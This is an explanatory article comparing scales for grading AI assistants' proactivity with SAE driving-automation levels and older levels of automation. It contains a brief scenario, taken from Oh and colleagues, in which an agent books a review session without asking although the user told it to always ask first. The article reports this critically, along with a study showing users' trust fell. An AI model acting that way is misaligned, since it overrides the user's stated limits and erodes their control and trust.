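# Levels of proactivity in AI assistants and how to measure them

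## What it means for an assistant to act unprompted

An AI assistant is proactive when it acts on a need it has inferred, without an explicit request for that act. It is reactive when it acts only on explicit request. The voice assistants that most people used first were reactive. *The New Social Image* (2026), a paper on AI and how colleagues see one another at work, lists Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant and Cortana as systems that need a command before they act. Assistants that run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots, can infer what a person may want next from a passing remark, a calendar or a sensor log. How much they should then do unprompted is a design choice, and researchers have proposed several scales to grade it. A proactivity level is a grade on one of these scales, and the same number can mean different things on different scales.

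*Towards Proactive Interactions for In-Vehicle Conversational Assistants Utilizing Large Language Models* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a range of proactivity with short dialogues about a car's air conditioning. In one, the driver says "Please turn on the air conditioner" and the assistant complies. In another, the driver says "I'm feeling hot" and the assistant offers to switch the air conditioning on. In a bolder version, the assistant switches it on and asks whether 25 degrees will do. In others, the driver says nothing, and the assistant either asks whether to set the driver's preferred 25 degrees or announces that it is doing so and leaves the driver to object.

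Du and colleagues treat plain compliance as reactive and place every other reply higher on a five-level scale of proactivity. Some of those placements are debatable. A driver who says "I'm feeling hot" to someone sitting by the controls is often politely asking for cooler air, so an assistant that responds may simply have understood an indirect request. The reply still leans towards proactivity because the assistant chose the remedy, when opening a window would also have answered the remark.

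The car that cools itself without saying anything is even harder to classify, because ordinary climate control has done that for decades. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, uses a thermostat to mark the boundary. A thermostat acts without a command when the temperature crosses a threshold, but this is a triggered output and doesn't show initiative. The car's act is proactive only if the assistant concluded, say from earlier trips, that this driver would want 25 degrees now. A car with such an assistant and one with ordinary climate control may look identical to the driver, and anyone who grades an assistant by its outputs alone will sometimes be unable to tell them apart.

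### Assumption and autonomy

Du and colleagues use two factors to describe how their dialogues differ. One is assumption, which is how much the assistant infers about what the user wants before being told. There is no assumption when the driver names the air conditioner, moderate assumption when the assistant interprets a complaint about the heat, and strong assumption when the driver says nothing and the assistant relies on the driver's history.

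Autonomy is how far the assistant carries out a task without the user's confirmation or supervision. Du and colleagues define it less consistently, at one point as the capability to execute tasks and at another as performing tasks without direct commands, which is close to the definition of proactivity itself. Their dialogues use the narrower sense of acting without confirmation. The assistant that asks about 25 degrees and the one that announces it make the same guess from the same history, and differ only in whether the driver has to agree first.

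Confirmation and veto both nominally leave the user in control, but they treat silence in opposite ways. An assistant that needs confirmation does nothing until the user agrees, while one subject to a veto acts unless the user stops it. Suppose an assistant proposes turning on the air conditioning and the driver is too busy merging into traffic to answer. The car stays warm under confirmation and gets cooler under a veto. This hardly matters for air conditioning, but with an assistant that sends messages or spends money, whether a message is sent or a purchase is made can depend on whether the user was paying attention.

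Du and colleagues trace the two ingredients to organisational psychology, where researchers had studied initiative in employees. Grant and Ashford's 2008 review, *The dynamics of proactivity at work*, treated proactive behaviour as anticipatory, self-initiated action meant to affect people or their surroundings. An article in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, links that review to a change in workplaces, where flat hierarchies and uncertain markets had created a demand for employees who start useful work without constant supervision. Parker and Collins (2010), writing in the *Journal of Management*, identified three elements: acting ahead of a future situation, taking control to cause change, and self-initiation, which the other two require. They reasoned that someone who has to be asked to change something is not in control of it. *Who is proactive and why?*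 (2013), a later chapter on differences between employees, also treats self-initiation as the element the others depend on.

Assumption is close in meaning to anticipation. Autonomy is less close to self-initiation, because by psychologists' measures a person can be proactive without having the authority to act. Parker and Collins analysed 622 managers' ratings of their own behaviour and found several distinct but related kinds of proactivity. One was "issue selling", in which a manager brings a trend or problem to the attention of senior leaders. The manager starts the process, but the leaders decide what to do.

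### Why proactivity is not autonomy

Autonomy and proactivity are also separate in software. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to move a program to a new database, and the agent works on it alone for ten hours. The agent is highly autonomous but still reactive, because the developer supplied the goal. Now suppose an assistant notices that a meeting clashes with the user's train, waits for a quiet moment and asks, "Shall I move it?" The assistant is proactive because it inferred a need that nobody mentioned, but it has very little autonomy because it won't change the calendar without consent.

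In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) centre their argument on the distinction between autonomy and proactivity. An agent is autonomous if it can act without supervision, and proactive if it decides whether and when to act without an explicit prompt. They also object to applying the common label "long-horizon" to agents just because they run for many steps. In their view, the label should apply where evidence arrives over time and the right action changes with it, including when the right action is to say nothing.

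Other researchers have put proactivity and autonomy on a single scale. *The New Social Image* reports a classification by Meurisch and colleagues (2020) that runs from reactive through proactive to autonomous. The ten-hour coding agent has no sensible place on that scale, because it is autonomous but never showed the initiative that is supposed to come first. In *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2025) write that designers of planning agents similarly treat sustained pursuit of a goal as a form of proactivity. They object that greater autonomy increases what an agent can commit to but does not show that it was right to step in.

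*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which the agent's autonomy varies while the inferred need stays the same. A user taking a language class has told the agent to always ask before adding a review session or reminder. On the second day, the agent sees that a new unit covers ordering in a café, finds a free 15 minutes the next evening and asks whether to book a review session. Two days later, it finds another unit and another free slot, and books a session without asking. Both bookings are sensible and neither conflicts with anything. The agent is equally proactive on both days, but on the later one it takes more autonomy than the user granted.

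Kaur and colleagues describe a model from organisational research that explains the limits of initiative by picturing a job as a doughnut. The centre represents prescribed duties, where departing from the rules endangers safety or coordination. The ring around it represents discretionary work, where initiative is welcome because people can correct the mistakes. Anything outside the ring is overreach. The model applies quite well to assistants, because a wrong cabin temperature is easy to undo but a wrong bank transfer may not be. However, the model relies on people sensing the boundary from shared norms and feedback. It doesn't protect against an agent that stays within its role but acts confidently on a misreading of the situation, which is the failure that most worries Kaur and colleagues.

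### Three definitions and three hard cases

Researchers agree that a proactive act is one that nobody explicitly requested. They disagree about what else it needs.

Oh and colleagues define proactivity as anticipatory behaviour meant to address a user's needs, opportunities or problems without an explicit request. The definition doesn't specify how the agent comes to act, so behaviour triggered by an external event, such as a calendar alert, still counts.

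Grosinger (2022), in *On Proactive Human–AI Systems*, adapts Grant and Ashford's formula and adds that the agent must initiate the action itself, in anticipation, on the basis of reasoning. A system that follows a hard-wired rule in response to an external trigger is reactive. Prediction also matters. A robot that brings a backpack to someone it sees packing for a hike is responding to the present, whereas a robot that foresees a thunderstorm at the destination can warn the hiker. Taken strictly, this disqualifies the assistant that cools a driver who is already hot. But the definition requires only that the action be meant to affect people or their environment, so an agent that pushes unwanted purchases would satisfy it. Grosinger also writes that proactivity implies a high degree of autonomy. That is true of starting an action, but the robot in the storm example only informs the hiker.

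Bui and Evangelopoulos give the least demanding definition, a single line that mentions neither prediction nor the user's needs. Because it includes the word "whether", an agent that considers sending a message and decides against it still counts as proactive. Grosinger agrees that an agent's reasoning can lead it to deliberately do nothing. Oh and colleagues define proactivity as behaviour that fills a gap, so it is unclear how silence fits their definition, although their test scenarios include cases where no intervention is needed.

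The definitions come apart on everyday cases. Some of the verdicts below are explicit in the papers, and others follow from applying the definitions.

| | A reminder the user scheduled | A clarifying question | Extra information in an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Reactive, because the user requested it | Outside their scope | Proactive |
| Grosinger | Reactive, because a fixed rule fires | Unclear | Proactive if it rests on reasoning about what is coming |
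| Bui and Evangelopoulos | A middle level, "Scheduled" | Proactive | Reactive if the agent runs only when prompted |

Whether an action is scheduled does not determine whether the assistant acted unprompted. A reminder that the user set on Monday for Friday is a delayed command. Bui and Evangelopoulos reserve a middle level for scheduled work because an agent that runs every morning may also use some judgement to filter and rank what it finds. In a shopping scenario by Oh and colleagues, the user only asks about the price of a monitor, and the agent is supposed to schedule its own stock check for the next morning. That check is also scheduled, but the agent decided that it was needed.

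Whether an assistant acts unprompted also depends on who made the request. If a colleague writes to ask the user for a document, the user's assistant may find it and draft the reply. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* does not count the colleague's message as a command to the assistant, because the colleague addressed the user and has no authority over the assistant. The draft is therefore proactive, even though someone asked for the document.

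Researchers disagree more about whether clarifying questions count as proactive than about whether reminders do. Oh and colleagues leave questions out because ambiguous requests are usually studied as a separate problem, a reason that has little to do with what proactivity is. Bui and Evangelopoulos make questioning one of an agent's four possible actions, along with notifying, drafting and staying silent. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Proactive Service Agents*, similarly have the agent choose among silence, asking, assisting and acting. Counting questions as proactive also has some support in psychology, where Parker and Collins counted an employee's request for feedback as proactive.

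Whether an assistant's question is proactive is best judged by what the question is about. "Which Anna do you mean?" is reactive because it serves a request the user has already made and adds no new need. "Shall I turn on the air conditioning?" proposes an act the user has not requested, so it is proactive. Many real questions fall between these, such as a request for a missing date that also reveals a deadline the user had forgotten.

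Extra information raises a different difficulty, because the agent is already responding to a request. In the monitor scenario the user asks, "Is that M27 really £150?" A good agent confirms the price and adds that the monitor will need a £10 cable to connect to the user's laptop. Oh and colleagues class this as proactive assistance triggered by the user, along with the work of an agent that is fixing one bug on request, finds a separate defect and repairs that too. So a reactive job can contain proactive acts, and the ten-hour coding agent may perform several before it finishes. Bui and Evangelopoulos grade the whole agent by what starts it running, which would put a chatbot on their lowest level even if its answers often included useful extra information. Their approach captures whether an agent can choose when to act. Oh and colleagues' approach works better for deciding whether a particular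 act was proactive, because the buyer who did not know about the cable gets the same unrequested help whether it comes inside an answer or in a separate message.

### Why researchers grade it

Designers need a described level of proactivity because an instruction to make an assistant "more proactive" gives them almost no guidance on what to build. Du and colleagues put the description of the chosen level into the language model's instructions and had the model check its draft reply against it before answering. Users need to know what to expect, as the language-class scenario illustrates. Oh and colleagues showed 30 participants week-long records of an agent that sometimes respected the user's wishes about approval and sometimes ignored them. Average trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the agent went from respecting those wishes to ignoring them, although its work remained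 correct. Evaluators need a stated level to judge whether an assistant has missed it. Without one, they could count the assistant that books the review session unasked as a success for its initiative or as a failure for its disobedience.

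## What driving-automation levels measure and how far the comparison holds

The best-known levels of this kind are the six levels of driving automation defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited by its number, J3016. They run from a car that a person drives unaided to one that can drive anywhere a person could. SAE International, an association of engineers, prepared the 2021 revision with the International Organization for Standardization. People who want to grade software, including assistants, often use these levels as a model. But the SAE levels measure how a person and a system divide the work of driving, which is closer to autonomy than to proactivity.

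### Who does what at each level

The driving-automation levels differ in who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and responds to it, who takes over when something goes wrong, and what conditions the system works in.

| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over on failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
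| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | User, after an alert | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, is a Level 1 feature because it handles speed and leaves the steering to the driver. At Level 2 the system handles both, but the driver has to keep watching the road and correct the system's mistakes. At Level 3 the driver can stop supervising but has to respond to an alert. In an example from SAE International, a feature for motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene it cannot handle. It alerts the user and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the user then steers around the crash.

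At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. If a component fails, the system turns on the hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder and parks, which SAE calls reaching a "minimal risk condition". Tan (2026), in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, a paper on software that rewrites its own code, says the difference between the levels is whether the car or a person is responsible for this fallback. A Level 4 car therefore doesn't necessarily drive better than a Level 3 car.

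SAE levels describe the roles that people and systems are meant to perform, whether or not they perform them properly. A user who falls asleep in a Level 3 car still has the job of taking over. A Level 5 car that meets one road it cannot manage does not drop to Level 4. SAE also holds that no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level, so the manufacturer assigns it based on the design. To test whether an assistant behaves at a given proactivity level, researchers need a different scale, whose levels a rater can recognise from behaviour.

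The September 2026 revision of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* rewords the short descriptions of the levels to make the differences clearer. Level 4, for instance, is now described as automated driving under defined conditions, "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk".

### Operational design domain

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) describes Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot as the first fully certified Level 3 system. In 2022 its domain was limited to certain stretches of German motorway at up to 60 km/h. By 2025 it covered the whole motorway network at up to 95 km/h,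 under certain conditions, which made the system much more useful but left it at Level 3.

SAE acknowledges that, for simplicity, it combines two separate matters in one set of levels: the division of roles and the conditions of use. Describing a feature properly therefore requires stating both. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because barriers keep everything else off the track. A Level 3 car that can drive in mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more advanced technology than these shuttles. For this reason, SAE treats the numbers as names for categories and does not rank Level 4 above Level 3.

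Level 5 is the only automated level without such limits. Even so, a Level 5 car only has to handle conditions that a typically skilled human driver could, so it may pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm.

### The older scale of permission

SAE adapted its levels from a 2013 scheme by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added Level 5. Automation research already had a much older scale, published in 1978 by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT. Their report on remotely operated underwater machines, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, listed ten levels at which a person and a computer might share a decision.

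At the bottom of Sheridan and Verplank's list, the human does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. Over the next few levels, the computer works out the options, then recommends one, then selects one. At level 5 (confirmation), it carries out its choice if the human approves, and at level 6 (veto), it tells the human in time to stop it. On this list, the car assistant that asks about 25 degrees is therefore at level 5, and the one that announces it is at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, the computer acts first. It always reports what it did at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9.

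At level 10, the computer also decides whether the job should be done at all. This is the only level on the list that clearly involves initiative, and it also has the least oversight. The assistant that offers to move a clashing meeting doesn't fit neatly at any level, because it decides that something needs doing, as at level 10, but waits for approval, as at level 5.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens built on the ten levels in 2000, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They graded four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system could be highly automated in its analysis but barely in its actions. Assistant scales that run from suggesting through asking to acting are closer to this tradition than to SAE's levels, because a car's user does not approve each steering movement.

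### Levels for assistants and agents

One proposed taxonomy of automated assistants is explicitly modeled on the SAE levels. It starts by grading the work of human administrative assistants on five levels, from passively performing assigned tasks (Level 1) to inferring what would be useful and doing it without supervision (Level 5). For example, when the boss calls a meeting, a Level 1 assistant puts it on the calendar. A Level 3 assistant also finds out the topic, and a Level 4 assistant asks which materials are needed and assembles them. A Level 5 assistant works out most of the materials from the topic and points out what else to prepare.

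The proposal also offers a second set of names closer to SAE's, from "no automation" to "requires minimal human input and review". It treats the two sets as interchangeable, but the first measures how much an assistant infers about what needs doing, and the second measures how much checking its work needs. For example, a program that pays the same invoices every month without error needs almost no review, even though it infers nothing about what needs doing.

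The work-output scale also mixes initiative with judgement. A Level 4 assistant might overreach by booking an expensive dinner and box seats at a Broadway show for a business traveller. Such overreach "should not happen" at Level 5, so an assistant with a great deal of initiative but poor judgement cannot reach the top level. This is reasonable for rating how good an assistant is, but it makes the scale a poor guide to how proactive the assistant is.

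Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user. They start from a definition in robotics, where autonomy means operating without a human operator for a long period. Their five roles are:

- **Operator (Level 1).** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand.
- **Collaborator (Level 2).** The user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
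- **Consultant (Level 3).** The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert advice.
- **Approver (Level 4).** The user steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
- **Observer (Level 5).** The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision. A very capable agent can work at Level 1 if its developer makes it leave the planning to the user, and a weak one can work at Level 5 on a simple task. This is close to SAE's view that a level expresses design intent.

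Unlike SAE, they propose a way to test for the level. An evaluator first runs the agent on its tasks with no user involved, then adds more involvement each round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. This procedure fits awkwardly with their definition because it partly measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, which depends on its capability. An agent that never consults anyone but often gets the answer wrong would fail the early rounds and receive a low autonomy level, even though its design gives the user nothing to do.

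### The argument from analogy

The case for grading assistants' proactivity in the way SAE grades cars depends on four premises:

1. SAE levels grade a system by how much of a person's job it takes over.
2. Shared labels for that division have helped engineers, lawmakers and the public.
3. An assistant also takes over parts of a person's job.
4. An assistant that takes over more of the job is more proactive.

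If all four are true, similar levels for assistants should grade their proactivity and bring similar benefits. Assistants do take over work, and there is good evidence that shared labels are useful. The doubtful assumption is that taking over more work means showing more initiative.

A driverless taxi can be fully autonomous and still wholly reactive. It can cross a city with nobody at the wheel, but it stays where it is until someone orders a trip. Tan likewise observes that full self-driving "never meant the car chooses your errands". SAE International defines the driving task to include steering, braking, watching for hazards and planning manoeuvres, but explicitly leaves out scheduling the trip and choosing the destination. In its example of a Level 5 vehicle, the user enters a destination and the vehicle goes there.

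SAE notes that a fleet operator may automate timing, routes and destinations for its own purposes. For example, an automated taxi might predict that a concert is about to end and drive to the venue before anyone books it. That taxi would be more proactive than one that waits at the depot, but both would have the same SAE level because the levels do not cover the choice of trip.

The levels also leave out some of what a car does unasked. Automatic emergency braking acts without a command, and a blind-spot warning alerts the driver unasked. SAE excludes both because the braking is momentary and the warning only gives information. Neither changes who is driving. It is debatable whether emergency braking is proactive or just a triggered output, like a thermostat's, but a car with it and no other driving automation is at Level 0 either way. A scale for proactive assistants would need to include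 warnings and brief interventions, because they make up much of what such assistants do.

Feng and colleagues' scale has the same gap. They illustrate all five levels with the same user request, for help understanding the economic effects of generative AI in the United States. The Level 5 agent researches and writes the whole report in response to that request, while the Level 1 agent may notice that the user has opened a search engine and suggest queries that nobody requested. In these examples, the least autonomous agent shows the initiative. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, so their scheme has no obvious way to describe an agent that starts without one.

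A scale can record who starts the work if its designer treats that as a separate question. Tan grades AI systems by which parts of their own design they may change, and gives each grade a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a person or a schedule triggers the change, while in the strong form the system itself detects that its current method has stopped working. People set the purpose in both forms. The AI may also do the same rewriting in both, so the difference between them is close to the difference between reactive and proactive behavior.

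### One task and many

Driving is also a much more uniform task than assistance. A driving-automation system always controls the same few things, and its main risk is a crash. An assistant may change a cabin temperature, draft an email and transfer money within a few minutes, and it would be strange to give it the same freedom in all three. A single level for the whole assistant would hide the differences that matter most to its user.

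SAE's levels offer a partial answer because they apply to individual features, not whole vehicles. One car can have Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. Similarly, a designer can grade how an assistant handles email separately from how it handles payments. Levels for telecommunications networks already work roughly this way. Tan describes them as grading execution, analysis, decision and intent separately, with people keeping control of intent the longest.

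Grading by feature is harder for assistants, though. A driver normally uses one driving feature at a time, while an assistant responding to a train delay may read a ticket, move a meeting and write to three colleagues. If it is allowed to edit the calendar freely but needs approval to send messages, it could move the meeting without telling the colleagues. The designer therefore has to grade the response as a whole, or apply the strictest limit that any part of it requires.

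Assistants also lack a general equivalent of pulling over, because a safe stop depends on the task. A car that stops safely at the roadside has usually limited the damage. An assistant that stops halfway through booking a trip may leave the user with a flight and no hotel, and one that stops before a deadline may cause the loss it was meant to prevent.

### Objections to levels in general

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for his work on user interfaces, objects to measuring automation on a single scale because this implies that a machine can gain control only if a person loses it. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he put human control and computer automation on separate axes and argued that good designs can have high levels of both. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer frames the picture, chooses the moment and can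 discard the result.

His objection is strong against Sheridan and Verplank's list, where almost every step up leaves the human less to decide. It is weaker against scales that only describe roles, but designers can easily read those as rankings in which higher is better. Proactivity scales carry the same risk. An assistant that prepares three drafts unasked and leaves the choice to the user may give the user more control, and a scale that ranks it below an assistant that sends a draft would not show this.

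Other critics object to the middle of the SAE scale. Tan calls Level 2 the worst configuration because the automation is good enough for drivers to trust, but they still have to catch its failures. Their attention declines as the system improves, so they are least prepared when a difficult failure comes. Level 3 has a related problem, because the system must detect that it is reaching its limits early enough for a distracted person to take over. Tan says this proved so awkward that Level 4 became the more practical target. His paper argues this by analogy and presents no driving data, but Halin and colleagues cite driving research that links automation to lower situational awareness and more distraction.

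Assistants that need approval can create the same problem, because approval is protective only to the extent that people pay attention when giving it. After approving fifty sensible suggestions, a user may approve the fifty-first without reading it. Feng and colleagues raise this worry about their approver role, and point out that an agent that needs one easy click may be about as risky as one that needs none.

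Halin and colleagues accept that SAE levels help regulators and manufacturers, but find them of limited value to drivers, who switch features on and off during a journey. In their simulator study, 29 people drove the same route six times and could use adaptive cruise control whenever they liked. They used it for less of the time in more complex conditions, with heavier traffic or roadworks. The exact pattern may not hold in real cars, because the simulator's cruise control had unusual controls and did not switch off when the driver braked. How much help people want from an assistant also depends on the situation, since a user who welcomes suggestions on a quiet morning may not want any during a presentation.

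SAE International's own magazine called the classification "perpetually controversial" in *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* (2021). Its defenders reply that people need common terms, even imperfect ones. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, credits it with giving engineers a shared vocabulary that later expanded to cover human roles. Lawmakers also use the vocabulary. China has published its first mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). Without agreed levels, that standard would have needed its own definition of which cars it covered.

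This defence supports having shared labels, but it doesn't show that any particular set of labels measures the right thing. J3016 imposes no safety requirements, and SAE warns against treating a lower level as unsafe. An assistant scale could be just as useful to designers and regulators, as long as they don't treat a high level as proof that the assistant helps well.

### What carries over to assistants

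The most useful practice to borrow is defining levels by what the person has to do. "The assistant may prepare a draft without being asked, but the user must read it and press send" is much clearer to a user than "highly proactive." The designer also has to state who may start the work, which SAE never needed to do because the user always orders the trip.

Assistants can also have stated conditions of use. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, describes a feature's level and operational design domain together as a promise to the public. The equivalent for an assistant might be that it may rearrange internal meetings during working hours but may not contact clients or spend more than £20. These limits are easy to check, but a condition such as "only when the user would welcome it" depends on a state of mind that no sensor can measure directly, so it will always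 be less certain than a speed limit.

Designers also need a plan for handing back control. SAE expects features up to Level 3 to switch off immediately when the user asks. At Levels 4 and 5, the system may delay, for instance until it has left a convoy whose vehicles are too closely spaced for a person to drive in safely. An assistant that has cancelled one flight but not yet booked the replacement is in a similar position. If the user tells it to stop, it should immediately stop making new commitments, explain what it has done, and give the user enough time to decide whether to finish the booking or undo the cancellation.

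## The main proactivity scales and what each counts as a higher level

No proactivity scale is as widely accepted as SAE's driving automation levels are among carmakers. In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, a study of in-car assistants, Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026) compared several published scales and found no consensus on which levels matter. Eight scales from the past two decades have three to five levels, and nearly all start with an assistant that waits for an instruction. They differ in what must increase for an assistant to reach a higher level.

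### Du and colleagues' five levels

Du and colleagues built their scale for in-car assistants, both to guide designers and as a benchmark for existing products. Each of their air-conditioning dialogues illustrates one level:

- **Level 1.** The assistant makes no assumptions and only carries out instructions, such as "Please turn on the air conditioner."
- **Level 2.** The assistant makes a preliminary judgement from a remark such as "I'm feeling hot", but asks before switching the air conditioning on.
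- **Level 3.** The assistant infers no more than at Level 2, but answers the same remark by switching the air conditioning on, and asks only whether 25 degrees is all right.
- **Level 4.** The assistant draws on a long record of the driver's behaviour and can start the conversation. It asks whether to set the driver's preferred 25 degrees, and the driver can confirm or adjust the proposal before anything happens.
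- **Level 5.** The assistant infers as much as at Level 4 and acts on it, with some explanation. When the driver gets in, it announces that it will set 25 degrees, and the driver can still reply "No, thanks."

Du and colleagues made user control a design constraint, so the driver can veto an action even at Level 5. A car that changed the temperature without telling the driver would fall outside the scale.

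The levels fit on a grid of assumption against autonomy:

| | Asks first | Acts |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | | Level 1 |
| Some assumption | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Strong assumption | Level 4 | Level 5 |

Level 1 belongs under "acts" because the assistant obeys the driver's command without asking a question, although the driver has already consented by giving the command. An assistant that answered "Please turn on the air conditioner" with "Are you sure?" would go in the empty cell.

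The levels are numbered row by row, so autonomy decreases from Level 3 to Level 4. A Level 3 assistant acts on a driver's passing complaint without asking, while a Level 4 assistant knows the driver's habits but still asks permission. Raising the setting from 3 to 4 would therefore not reduce the number of questions.

Levels 2 to 5 can be scored on assumption, with 1 for some and 2 for strong, and on autonomy, with 0 for asking and 1 for acting. Level 2 is then (1, 0), Level 3 is (1, 1), Level 4 is (2, 0) and Level 5 is (2, 1). One level is clearly above another if it scores at least as high on both factors and higher on at least one. By that test, Level 5 is the highest and Level 2 the lowest. Levels 3 and 4 have no clear order because each scores higher on one factor, so ranking them depends on which factor counts for more.

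The ranking of Levels 3 and 4 depends on how much each factor counts. If a step of assumption has weight *a* and a step of autonomy has weight *b*, Level 3 scores *a* + *b* and Level 4 scores 2*a*, so Level 4 is higher only if *a* is greater than *b*. Du and colleagues in effect compare assumption first and use autonomy to break ties. A scale that compared autonomy first would be just as consistent and would swap Levels 3 and 4.

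The best defence of the existing order is that the driver speaks first at Levels 2 and 3, while the assistant speaks first at Levels 4 and 5. If starting the exchange is what matters most in proactivity, Level 4 should rank higher even though the assistant asks.

But speaking first and inferring a lot do not always go together. On a driver's first trip, an assistant with no history could still ask "Are you warm enough?", speaking first on a weak guess. Years later, if the driver complains of the heat, the assistant might set the temperature to 22 degrees because this driver always wants that on summer afternoons. That is a strong inference, but it comes in reply to a remark, so neither case has an obvious level.

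### Scales based on who decides

Isbell and Pierce proposed their interface-proactivity continuum in 2005, adapting Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels to everyday computing. Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Trust in Proactive Conversational Assistants*, describe its five points, which run from least to most proactive. At the first, users do everything themselves. At the second, an alert tells the user to pay attention, and at the third, a notification tells the user what to pay attention to. At the fourth, a suggestion offers several options, and at the fifth, the system decides and acts on the user's behalf.

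In a car that is low on fuel, the alert might be a chime and the notification a message that the tank is nearly empty. The suggestion would offer two filling stations, and full automation would change the route to one of them. Each step leaves the driver less to work out but makes a mistake more serious, because a system that acts without asking can act against the user's goals. The continuum has no separate point for an assistant that picks one station and changes the route unless the driver objects, although Sheridan and Verplank's list had a level for this.

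Kraus and colleagues turned the continuum into four actions for conversational assistants: none, notification, suggestion and intervention. They introduced the set in 2020 and defined it more formally in 2021, merging alerts and notifications into one level. In their experiment, people planned do-it-yourself projects on a laptop with a small humanoid robot beside it. One task was to decide how to join the parts of a wooden nesting box.

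- **None.** The robot gives advice only when the user asks for it.
- **Notification.** The robot offers help, and the user can take up the offer or ignore it.
- **Suggestion.** The robot recommends the cordless screwdriver, explains that it saves time, and expects a yes or no.
- **Intervention.** The robot announces that it has chosen the screwdriver, gives the same reason, and moves on to the next step.

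The name of the top level, "intervention", is confusing because a notification also intervenes in the ordinary sense. *Improving Proactive Dialog Agents Using Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Kraus, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) describes the four actions as degrees of interference in what the user does. Kraus, Wagner and colleagues used the same actions again in a business game. At the notification level, the assistant said only "I have a suggestion for you!" and waited. At the intervention level, it chose the company's research direction itself and the game moved on.

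This order is cleaner than Du and colleagues' because its levels differ only in how much of the decision the robot took over. The robot knew the best option at every level, and in one version of the experiment it always stepped in eight seconds after the choices appeared. The scale's scope is narrow, though. Kraus and colleagues write a proactive action as *pa*(*u*), a function of the action *u* that the user is about to take. This notation suits an assistant that helps with the next step of a job in progress, but it is less suited to one that raises a problem the user had no plan to deal with.

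Kraus and colleagues also describe the continuum as running from unobtrusive to highly obtrusive, but higher levels are not always more obtrusive. A loud alert can break a driver's concentration, while an assistant that quietly changes a setting may go unnoticed. *ProVoice* (Susak, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy and obtrusiveness as separate design choices. Its virtual-reality driving simulator had one setting for the assistant's level of autonomy and others for the volume of its alerts, the transparency of its symbol and the glow inside the cabin.

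Susak and colleagues took their autonomy levels from the same five-step model as Zepf and colleagues, who developed theirs in a workshop with six experts, three from universities and three from industry. The experts brainstormed, grouped and voted on possible levels, and three of the paper's authors then settled the list:

- **Level 0.** The user performs the task without support.
- **Level 1.** The user performs the task with support, such as a suggestion or a preselected option.
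- **Level 2.** The system performs the task if the user approves.
- **Level 3.** The system performs the task unless the user vetoes it.
- **Level 4.** The system performs the task.

Each higher level on this scale leaves the user less to do. The scale has separate levels for actions the user must approve and actions the user can veto, whereas the scale by Kraus and colleagues goes directly from suggestions that need an answer to actions the assistant has already taken. Zepf and colleagues call their levels "levels of autonomy" and write that proactivity needs some autonomy and adds initiative to it. They did not design the list to measure initiative alone.

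The lowest and highest levels are less clearly defined than the middle ones. Zepf and colleagues label Level 0 "reactive", but a voice assistant that switches on the air conditioning when told to is reactive and still performs the task. It could equally be at Level 2 if the command counts as approval. Level 4 covers everything from a system that always reports what it has done to one that never does, a range that Sheridan and Verplank divide into four levels.

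### Two scales with three levels

Peng and colleagues (2019) studied a service robot that helped people make decisions. At their low level, the robot makes no assumptions and the user must state their need. At the medium level, it guesses the need and lets the user verify the guess. At the high level, it makes strong assumptions. Kraus and colleagues write that it then takes action directly, while *The New Social Image* says it either suggests an action or takes one. Under the second description, a robot that proposes a purchase and a robot that makes it could both count as high.

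Assumption and autonomy rise together on this scale, so its order looks natural. It leaves out the case of a robot that acts boldly on a vague hint, so it avoids the problem between Du and colleagues' Levels 3 and 4.

In *Exploring User Expectations of Proactive AI Systems*, Meurisch, Müller and colleagues asked 272 people in their daily lives how much initiative assistants should take. They class systems as reactive, proactive or autonomous, refining an earlier continuum by Sarikaya. According to *The New Social Image*, a proactive system gives alerts or recommendations without being asked but leaves the action to the user. For example, a fitness app might suggest a walk after a day of sitting. An autonomous system decides and acts without prior confirmation.

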